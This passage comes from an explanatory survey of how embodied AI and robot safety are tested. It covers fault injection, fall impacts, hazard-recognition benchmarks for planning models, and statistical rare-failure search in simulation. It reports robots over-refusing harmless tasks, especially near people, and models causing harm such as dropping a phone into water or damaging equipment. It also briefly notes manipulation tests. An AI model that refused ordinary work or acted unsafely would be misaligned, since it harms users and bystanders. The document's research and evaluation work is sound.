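Over all 75 runs, the script succeeded in 64 percent and the language model in 44 percent. The whole difference came from the runs with corrupted plans. In the other 60 runs, both planners succeeded in the same 33, or 55 percent, and failed in the rest. The slippery gripper, for example, dropped the block in the same runs whichever planner was used. Without the baseline, the language model's failures could easily be mistaken for evidence that it plans badly when something goes wrong.

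The 55 percent success rate includes the ten runs without a fault. In the 50 runs with a fault, each planner succeeded 23 times, or 46 percent. The outdated positions were also a mild test, because the simulator had only half a second of history. The block's reported position was never off by more than 2.5 cm, which was within the gripper's tolerance.

Corrupting the plan was not a matched test of the script and the language model, because the script doesn't write text and the fault never reached it. The result shows that the program rejected damaged plans and kept the arm still, which is probably the safest response. By Joy's formula, the mildest setting should have damaged fewer than half of the plans, yet the language model failed in all five runs at that setting.

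The perfect agreement in the other runs is also not very surprising, because both planners issued much the same sequence of commands once and neither checked for a slip so it could pick the block back up. With the same commands, controller and random draws, the outcomes could hardly differ. The experiment shows that the language model's plans were as good as the script's for this one task, but it didn't test whether a planner that reacted to a dropped block would do better.

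Joy used only five runs for each fault and severity. With mild gripper slip, three of the five runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23 to 88 percent. The runs in which the hand went beyond its reach were even less informative, because the block ended up at the same distance from the target in all five runs of each group, making them effectively a single run.

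Both planners failed in all of those runs, but at the medium setting the script left the block 22 cm from the target, while the language model left it 32 cm away. At the mild and medium settings, the safety monitor recorded incidents only for the language model.

The monitor also missed almost anything that could hurt a person. It counted a contact as a violent collision only above 3,000 newtons, more than ten times the limit for a brief impact on the back of a hand. Joy chose this threshold to stay above the forces of normal gripping, which reached 2,000 to 2,600 newtons in the simulator. A real gripper pressing that hard would crush most household objects, so the simulated forces were probably unrealistic.

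### Faults on real machines

Hardware tests of VLA models with joint faults have been small and careful. Jo and colleagues locked joint 4 or joint 5 of a real WidowX arm and tested π0.5 on moving a bowl. The model failed every time without J-PARC and succeeded in most trials with it. They understandably left out the other joints, because locking them made the task nearly impossible or put the robot at risk, so the faults most likely to cause damage were not tested on hardware.

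Khoshnazar and colleagues tested a real Franka Panda arm and locked its joints in software, partly to avoid triggering the arm's protective reflex. CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 13 of 30 for the comparison module. The researchers did not report hardware trials with the uncorrected model, so the total improvement on hardware is unknown. A software lock also does not reproduce the jolt of a real jam or the arm's reaction to it, both of which could affect someone standing nearby.

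*FactoryBench* recorded industrial arms during normal runs and with 27 types of deliberately introduced fault, including gripper failures, wrong settings and collisions. The 8,983 recordings contain data from more than 100 sensor channels, including joint torques and estimated contact forces. Because the arms followed scripted paths, the recordings can show how a fault appears in a machine's measurements, but not how a learned policy would respond to it.

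Drone researchers have gone further in damaging the machine itself. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) stopped a motor by software, removed a propeller, and hit the propeller of a hovering drone with a wooden stick. After the blow, the drone's software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The 1.15-kilogram drone dropped from 1 metre to 45 centimetres, then climbed back while spinning almost twice a second. It later flew through a forest with a failed rotor.

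Stopping a motor by software is the easiest fault to inject, but the drone handled it better than a lost propeller. In simulated flights along a curved path, the software took 28 milliseconds to detect a stopped motor and 184 milliseconds to detect a lost propeller, because a motor without its propeller still turns and the software has to detect the missing thrust instead. The drone recovered in all 20 simulated flights with a stopped motor and in 18 of 20 with a lost propeller.

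Gravina and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to keep a four-legged robot walking after any one of its 12 joints lost power. In the simulated tests, the fault began after 5 seconds. Over the next 20 seconds, they recorded how closely the robot followed its commands and how long it stayed up. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. The real robot kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee lost power. They tested uneven ground only in simulation because the real robot had no system for measuring the terrain. The time a 68-kilogram robot stays up is a useful safety measure, but it doesn't capture what the robot hits if it falls.

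### Measuring how hard the machine hits

Research on falling humanoid robots comes closest to measuring that. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces of the methods tested, with impacts above 400 newtons. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a policy that learned in simulation to fall more gently, for example by pulling in the legs to lower the pelvis. It cut peak contact force by 68.3 percent compared with the robot's normal policy. But a controlled fall needs working motors, so neither paper's method offers much protection after a complete loss of power.

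Padding still works when a robot loses power. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a soft material that stiffens on impact. They simulated 1,300 falls of a humanoid robot, including 400 after a power cut, to find out where it would hit the ground. They also dropped real robot joints onto concrete from a height of 1 metre. Bare joints failed after about 20 drops and damaged the floor, while padded ones still worked after more than 40. A padded 42-kilogram humanoid survived drops from 3 metres and tumbles down long staircases.

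These measurements mainly show what a fall does to the robot and the floor. The padding kept most impact pressures below 10 megapascals, the lowest pressure the measuring film could detect. That is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the ISO/TS 15066 limit of 380 for a brief impact on the back of a hand. The figures aren't directly comparable, because flesh would spread the blow more than concrete does, but a blank film still doesn't show that the robot could fall on someone without hurting them.

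A better test would introduce the fault and measure the injury it could cause. FailBench already records contact forces, so a tester could shut down a simulated shoulder joint above a model of a hand and compare the peak force with the human limits. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture of an arm that fell onto a table after such a shutdown, but their experiment covered only dropped blocks. On a real robot, testers could put a force-measuring dummy under the arm before cutting the power.

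## Testing whether the model recognises a dangerous situation

A robot can start a fire even when nothing is broken. If someone asks it to heat a pie wrapped in aluminium foil, it might put the pie in the microwave with the foil still on and press start. Every movement would be accurate, but the model that planned them would have missed the hazard. A model can also recognise a hazard but deal with it too late, for example by wiping a dirty plate after putting food on it.

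Such plans often come from a general-purpose model that looks at the scene, divides the task into steps, and passes each step to a VLA model or a programmed skill. Conventional checks on speed, force and collisions don't help much here, because a robot can pass all of them while lowering a phone into a bowl of water. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) calls this concern semantic safety.

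Testers can show the model a description or picture of the pie and ask what could go wrong. They can ask for a written plan and have a person or another model grade it. Or they can let the model act, in a simulator or on a real robot, and check what happens at each step. Asking questions takes the fewest resources and letting the model act takes the most, but only the last method shows whether the model notices hazards that appear during the task, such as a stain on a plate that was in a closed cupboard at the start.

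### An early test of written plans

EARBench (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), earlier named *EAIRiskBench*, is an early example of plan grading. GPT-4o wrote safety tips for 28 settings, such as kitchens, hotels and factories. For each tip, it also wrote a scene and an instruction meant to lead a robot to act against the tip. Half of the 2,636 cases described the scene in text and half showed it in a generated image. The model under test wrote a plan, and a language model judged whether the plan included the danger.

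The scores are now out of date, but across 12 models available in 2024, an average of 95.75 percent of plans were dangerous. A general reminder about safety lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points on average, and supplying the specific tip lowered it by about 14. The order of steps also mattered. Llama 3.1-8B's plan for disposing of used syringes failed because it gave the correct warning only after the dangerous step.

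In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) gave written safety rules and 1,121 of the image cases to Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that Google released in July 2026. The model refused 846 cases (75 percent). The researchers counted a plan as a refusal if it removed the hazard or substituted a safer task. The 2024 results were graded differently, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a general reminder did so little in 2024 that much of the improvement is probably real. The researchers also found that some of the refusals were unstable.

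### Checking precautions at the right moment

*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests models as they act in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. At each step the model sees the scene from several cameras and chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing one object on another. The simulator carries out the action and returns new images.

Each risk has a safety condition and a risky step that triggers the check. For 24.2 percent of the risks, the condition must hold before the step. For example, the plate must be clean before the robot puts the apple on it. For the other 75.8 percent, the robot must meet the condition afterwards, for example by turning off the stove after using it.

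Lu and colleagues report how often each model completed its task and how often it did so while meeting every triggered condition. They also report safety recall:

$$\text{safety recall} = \frac{\text{triggered conditions that the robot met}}{\text{all triggered conditions}}$$

The evaluation ran 16 models with three kinds of prompt. One gave a general reminder to consider hazards, another told the model to list the risks before planning, and the third stated the exact safety conditions. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage completed safely. The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

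| Model | General reminder | List risks first | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.8 / 6.8 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.3 / 3.7 | 3.1 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 29.8 | 57.1 / 45.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.1 / 19.9 | 18.0 / 10.6 | 39.1 / 24.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 57.8 / 23.6 | 42.2 / 21.1 | 61.5 / 36.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4 / 32.3 | 52.2 / 28.0 | 72.1 / 42.2 |
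| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 11.8 / 3.1 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B-MPO | 47.8 / 23.6 | 44.7 / 25.5 | 52.8 / 35.4 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 57.6 / 24.8 | 54.7 / 29.2 | 63.4 / 44.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 27.6 / 8.6 | 34.4 / 19.6 | 20.9 / 11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 / 22.5 | 22.5 / 13.8 | 30.0 / 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
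| Gemini-2.5-flash | 77.5 / 33.8 | 67.5 / 40.0 | 76.3 / 65.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.2 / 58.8 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
| Average | 48.1 / 21.6 | 35.9 / 21.3 | 44.0 / 32.2 |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of tasks, but about 58 percent of those successes were unsafe. It met 81.5 percent of the conditions that applied after a risky step but only 16.7 percent of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can tell from its list of past actions that the stove is still on, but has to look at the plate to notice a stain.

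Telling models to list the risks first made them take more precautions but complete fewer tasks. Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 9.3 points in safety recall and an average loss of 9.4 points in completed tasks, but their published scores for the 16 models give a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 12.2. The share of tasks completed safely barely changed, from 21.6 to 21.3 percent. The prompt helped some models, including Gemini-2.5-pro, which rose from 42.5 to 52.5 percent. GPT-4o stayed at 33.8 percent and completed far fewer tasks overall.

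A model can score high on safety recall while completing very few tasks. When given the conditions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B met every one that applied before a risky step, but it completed only 1.8 percent of its tasks, so it probably reached few risky steps. The share of tasks completed safely is a better basis for comparing models. IS-Bench's scenes have no people moving around in them, and the models tested on it date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

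### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests began with questions about scenes and have moved towards decisions during a task. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0. Generative models turned US hospital reports of real injuries into 319 text scenarios and 287 short videos, and human raters supplied the correct answers. The test also includes 164 images to check whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot. For example, the model might read that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg, and then have to point to the objects it could safely lift.

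GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in text scenarios 92.3 percent of the time on average. They were worse at judging how an action would affect the risk, which the best model got right 74 percent of the time. In the test of robot limits, models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. In the video test, models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

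*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the tools that move the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google's announcements don't give a score for it and refer readers to a separate safety report.

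Two other safety tests do have published scores, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows in a chart and *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives as numbers. One test measures how well a model follows physical safety instructions, and the other whether it detects people nearby, which matters if the model also serves as a collision monitor.

| Model | Safety instructions | People within 1 metre |
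|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

About four months after Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 came out, its successor doubled its score on safety instructions. One reason to be cautious about this gain is that a little targeted training can raise such scores a lot. In the ASIMOV-2.0 study, Jindal and colleagues trained an earlier Gemini robotics model on 200 extra examples made by the same process as the test, and it then broke fewer limits than any major model they had tested. The improvement may be real for that type of question without carrying over to a cluttered kitchen.

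Google does not present the model as a sufficient safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, in which "no single slice is a perfect barrier". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this would rule out much ordinary housework. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, makes the related criticism that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but does not certify the whole system or determine what a robot may do at a particular site.

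### Whether safe answers predict safe actions

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models' answers about hazards with their actions. The study added six categories of hazard to simulated kitchen tasks and tested eleven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families. The models could accurately recognise the hazards when asked about them, but removed them far less often when they had to plan and act.

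The IS-Bench results also suggest that a model's ability to describe risks is a poor guide to how safely it will act. Lu and colleagues asked each model to describe the risks before it started. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 50.2 percent of them and GPT-4o named 53.3 percent, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed only 6.8 percent of tasks safely, compared with 33.8 percent for GPT-4o. Much of that gap reflects general competence, since the smaller Qwen model rarely finished a task.

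The two teams explain the problem differently. GPT-4o met 91.2 percent of the triggered conditions once the prompt stated them, so Lu and colleagues think models mainly fail to notice risks. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues found that models recognise hazards but don't act on them. Both could be right, because a question about hazards is itself a hint that there may be one, and a robot busy making tea gets no such hint. In that case, a high score on questions would show that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that it will use it unprompted.

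RoboRisk is a more recent test of action. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six current models control of a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions were dangerous from the start, such as putting a phone in water. In other tasks, the danger was in the robot's path (a laptop between a cup and its coaster), appeared suddenly (a cat jumping into the laundry basket), or depended on memory (a request to hand over a pan that was being heated earlier in the task). Another group of tasks tested whether the models resisted deliberate manipulation, which has led language-controlled robots to act harmfully.

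The models caused harm in 9.06 to 76.92 percent of runs, counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The highest figure equals 10 in 13, so it probably comes from the small set of physical tasks and is imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, although the earlier Claude Opus 5 had scored 95.9 percent on safety instructions in Google's chart. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the gap between answers and actions, but it is a good reason not to accept tests of answers as a substitute for tests of actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation of a frontier model in which testing on real robots stopped after unsafe actions damaged the equipment.

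### Scenarios and grades written by models

Language models wrote most of the scenarios in EARBench, IS-Bench and ASIMOV-2.0. This makes large tests affordable, but a model is unlikely to write a test for a hazard it doesn't know about. GPT-4o wrote the cases for EARBench and IS-Bench and was also one of the models tested on them, so the tests may leave out hazards that it fails to recognise. ASIMOV-2.0 has less of this problem because its injury scenarios are based on real accidents.

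Human checks catch some of the errors. For IS-Bench, people ran a reference plan in the simulator for every task, which shows that each task has a safe solution. For ASIMOV-2.0, five people rated each text scenario and video, and Jindal and colleagues discarded those the raters disagreed on too much. Discarding them makes the remaining answers more reliable but also removes ambiguous situations, which may be the ones where a robot most needs to stop and ask.

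Model graders need checking as well. Zhu and colleagues compared EARBench's automatic grader with the majority verdict of five people on 200 plans. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.48 when the grader was given only the scene and the plan, and 0.85 when it was also given the safety tip. So a model can grade fairly well if it is told which hazard to look for, but it would be much less reliable at finding a danger that the scenario's writer hadn't thought of. For its main scores, IS-Bench uses the simulator instead of a model to check each condition, such as whether the stove is off, but the simulator can check only the conditions that someone wrote down.

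### Robots that refuse too much

All of EARBench's instructions are dangerous, so a robot that refused every instruction would get a perfect safety score. For the same reason, Gemini Robotics ER 2's 75 percent refusal rate doesn't show how often the model would refuse harmless requests.

RoboRisk reports safe successes as well as harm, which exposes a robot that avoids harm by refusing every task. Refusing counts as a safe success in the 29 simulated tasks with a dangerous instruction, but not in tasks the robot could complete safely. A robot that refused everything would therefore have a harm rate of zero but a safe success rate of about 32 percent. Similarly, 193 of the 287 videos in ASIMOV-2.0 show no realistic risk of injury, so a model that always raised the alarm would be right only about a third of the time.

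Over-caution may also be worse on real robots than in simulation. Zhu and colleagues found that some models worked smoothly in simulated scenes but became overly cautious in similar real ones when people were near the physical arm. They call this the human-presence gap. A developer who tuned a model's caution only in simulation could end up with a robot that refuses ordinary tasks around people, such as handing someone a cup.

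RoboRisk's scoring doesn't fully separate poor judgment from poor physical skill. Outside the tasks with dangerous instructions, a robot that refuses to move a cup usually gets the same label, "safe incomplete", as one that tries but can't grip it. Testers could distinguish these cases by recording why each run ended and by pairing every dangerous task with a harmless version, such as the same laundry basket without the cat.

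## Finding rare failures in simulation

Hand-written tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of, such as a cat jumping into a robot's laundry basket. Testers can also use a simulator to find dangerous situations that nobody has written down, by running the system many times under varied conditions. A single simulated crash is enough to show that the system can fail, but estimating how often it will fail also requires knowing how common each set of conditions is in real use.

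*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) also separates finding failures from estimating their probability. Most of these methods only need to run the system, not inspect it, so they work on neural networks too large to verify mathematically.

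### Why random runs are wasteful

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws conditions at random, as often as they occur in reality, and counts the failures. If the true probability is $p$ and the tester makes $N$ runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, estimating its rate with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 10 million runs. Around 100 of them end in failure, and testers learn little from the rest about how the system fails. If each run takes ten seconds, one computer needs more than three years.

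### Searching for a failure

Falsification is a search for conditions that make the system break a safety rule. It usually relies on the robustness margin, which is negative when a run breaks the rule. An optimiser changes the starting conditions, disturbances or injected faults, and uses the margin to measure whether each change brought the system closer to failure.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps into its lane and stands still. The rule is that the car must stop at least 1 metre short. The optimiser can change the distance $D$ at which the pedestrian steps out, the delay $\tau$ before the brakes act, and the deceleration $a$, which is lower on a wet road. With speed $v$, the margin is

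$$\rho = D - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a} - 1$$

| Run | Pedestrian's distance | Delay | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 11.25 m | 7.75 m |
| 2 | 20 m | 0.8 s | 8 m/s² | 14.25 m | 4.75 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 0.8 s | 5 m/s² | 18 m | 1 m |
| 4 | 18.5 m | 0.8 s | 5 m/s² | 18 m | −0.5 m |
| 5 | 17 m | 0.8 s | 5 m/s² | 18 m | −2 m |

The first three runs are safe, but the optimiser uses the falling margin to guide its search. In run 4 the car stops half a metre from the pedestrian, which breaks the rule without causing an injury. In run 5 it hits the pedestrian at about 3 metres per second.

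A real test has no formula for the margin, so the optimiser can find it only by running the simulator. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) tested a rule-based driving policy at a crosswalk with a pedestrian. The conditions can also change during a run. If a tester varies three disturbances ten times a second for ten seconds, the optimiser must choose 300 numbers.

A search that always moves to a lower margin can get stuck, because every small change may look safer even when a larger one would lead to a crash. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that raises the margin. They also warn that a margin built from several quantities can be dominated by whichever has the largest numbers. For example, if a margin combines force in newtons with distance in metres, force may determine the search's direction almost entirely.

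*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification tends to settle on one type of failure, so fixing that failure may leave others undiscovered. Falsification can also return crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as hitting a pedestrian who leaps out two metres ahead of the car. Some testers therefore penalise implausible behaviour, for instance by requiring the other simulated drivers to obey traffic law.

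### The most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Say the slow brakes in run 5 occur in 1 of 50 approaches, the wet road in 1 of 10, and a pedestrian at that distance in 1 of 100. If these are independent, all three occur together once in 50,000 approaches. The car would also hit a pedestrian who stepped out 10 metres ahead on a dry road, with a margin of −2.25 metres. Suppose this second crash happens once in a million approaches. A search for the lowest margin would select it, but adaptive stress testing would select the first crash because it is 20 times as likely.

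Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a program to choose the disturbances by trial and error. Its reward for choosing disturbance $x$ in state $s$ is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance. Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest reward.

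Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

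These percentages measure how often a deliberate search succeeded in causing a near collision from starting positions that already made one likely, so they are not accident rates. In a separate set of about 75 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 0.036 percent, compared with 0.044 percent for TCAS, which ACAS X was designed to replace.

The causes of the failures were more informative than the number of failures. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to climb at the same rate, so they came together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Several other failures were less useful because they involved a pilot flying hard in the opposite direction to the instruction before obeying it, which Lee and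 colleagues considered very rare in practice.

They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters that only one of them handled safely. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. After retraining a robot's policy, a developer could use the same comparison to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

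The most likely path to a failure doesn't show how common the failure is. Lee and colleagues give one near collision a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is useful for ranking it against others but is not the probability that it will happen. A type of failure with thousands of moderately likely paths can be more common than the type with the most likely path. A search that finds no failure is also inconclusive, because it may have missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, points out that neither stress testing nor probability estimation covers every scenario, so neither can guarantee how a system will perform.

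### Sampling failures more often

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails without waiting for failures to turn up by chance. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects for this by giving each run a weight. If conditions $x_i$ have probability $p(x_i)$ in reality and $q(x_i)$ in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

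The last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bad combination of wet road, slow brakes and a late pedestrian occurs in 1 of 10,000 approaches, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those. The true collision probability is then 1 in 100,000. The tester makes 2,000 runs and uses the bad combination in half of them. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. With about 100 collisions, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is 1 in 100,000. Its relative standard error is just under 10 percent. Reaching the same precision would take about 10 million runs if the bad combination came up only at its natural rate.

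Suppose the car also hits children who run out from behind a parked van. This happens in 1 of 50,000 approaches, under otherwise ordinary conditions, and the tester doesn't know about it. The true collision probability is then 3 in 100,000. The 1,000 ordinary runs have a 98 percent chance of containing no such collision, in which case the tester reports 1 in 100,000 with an apparent error of 10 percent. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, more than 30 times too high. Over many repeated tests the estimates would average out to the true probability, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong.

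The usual warning signs would not help here. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for large weights or a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would provide the same information. In this example, no weight exceeds 2, and the effective sample size is about 1,000 of the 2,000 runs, which looks adequate.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that allows for failures the test may have missed. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the region where they expect failures and the rest from ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$,

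$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\bar Z$ is the importance sampling estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. For the 2,000 runs above, with $\alpha$ at one half and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.9 percent, roughly 860 times the estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the last term. A plain random test of 2,000 runs without a failure would give a tighter bound of 0.15 percent. The enormous saving therefore applies to the estimate, and a tester who needs a guarantee will still need many more runs.

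Dietrich and colleagues tried the bound on a simulated car braking behind another, where the true failure probability was about 0.85 percent. The new bound approached the true value faster than the standard bound from random runs. On a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the gain was small. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38 percent and the standard one 1.43 percent, against a true value of about 1.37 percent. The region they had learned for the drone left out some of the failures. Failures were not very rare in either example, at about 1 in 118 runs for the car and 1 in 73 for the drone, so the results are weak evidence of how well the bound works for failures that occur once in 100,000 runs.

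Much therefore depends on finding the dangerous regions first. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, train a program to cause failures, use what it learned to decide where to sample, and then apply the weights. For learned systems, Corso and colleagues describe a method that takes hints from the failures of earlier versions of a policy, which fail more often but in related ways. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long runs with many possible states, and propose one that adapts the sampling to the current state.

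### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose the margin falls below 5 metres in a tenth of all runs. The tester keeps those runs, makes slightly altered copies of them, and finds that a tenth of the new runs fall below 3 metres. If it takes five such stages to reach a negative margin, the failure probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

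With 4,500 independent runs at each of five stages, or 22,500 in all, the relative standard error would be about 10 percent. Real tests need more runs because the copied runs resemble one another and so are not independent.

Splitting works well when near misses lead gradually to failures, but it can miss a failure that gives no warning. For example, the car's software might overlook pedestrians in a particular yellow coat, while runs with other pedestrians may have low margins for unrelated reasons, such as a wet road. The tester keeps copying the wet-road runs and may discard the few with a yellow coat, so the final estimate leaves out that type of accident.

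### Where the simulator is wrong

All these estimates describe the simulated system. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on real hardware, and more simulated runs don't reduce it. DNV employs one of Dietrich's co-authors, and its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* states that the guarantee holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the probabilities for operating conditions are right.

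The braking test shows how much a safety calculation can depend on one assumed number. Dietrich and colleagues calculated which starting distances and speeds were safe for a car that could brake at 8 m/s². When they simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s², it crashed from about 1 in 118 of those starting conditions.

Contact is particularly hard to simulate. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list inaccurate contact physics and friction among the main causes of the gap between simulation and reality, along with differences in lighting and texture that affect camera images. Earlier experiments had produced doubtful forces, including simulated grips of more than 2,000 newtons. Searching for failures can make this problem worse, because an optimiser rewarded for high contact force may find a flaw in the physics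 engine instead of one in the robot. Testers should check a sample of the failures in a second simulator or, where it is safe, on hardware.

Simplified models of sensors and people can bias a result in either direction, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft noise-free radar, which probably hid some failures. Their simulated pilots always obeyed, exactly five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one. Real pilots vary more; the Lion Air captain, for example, waited ten seconds to use the electric trim. But the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced would be even rarer in real flight.

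Some developers now replace the physics engine with a learned video simulator, which predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. This avoids building every scene by hand, but the simulator can show events that would not happen in reality. *Physical AI* reports that one such simulator, Ctrl-World, matched real trials on how well robots followed instructions but underestimated how often they completed the task, because of errors in contact and motion. The survey also describes a study that checked the video model Veo's rankings of eight versions of a policy against more than 1,600 real trials on five two-armed tasks. Checks on that scale are sensible, although they offset some of the work that the simulator saves. Video also doesn't measure force directly, so testers can't use it alone to check a force limit.

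### Combining simulated and real trials

A tester can measure the gap on a few real trials and use it to correct a large number of simulated ones. SureSim, the method that Badithela and colleagues propose, runs a policy on $n$ setups both in reality and in simulation, and on $N$ more in simulation only. In its simpler form, the estimate of the average real score is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j$$

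where $Y$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one. If a robot scores 80 percent in the large simulated set, and on the paired setups it scores 75 percent in simulation but 65 percent in reality, the corrected estimate is 70 percent.

Badithela and colleagues tested a real robot arm on picking up and placing toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The table shows results with 60 paired evaluations. For the first policy, each evaluation averaged five real attempts with one object. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated scores predicted the real ones perfectly.

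| Policy and test | Correlation | Real testing saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | More than 25% |
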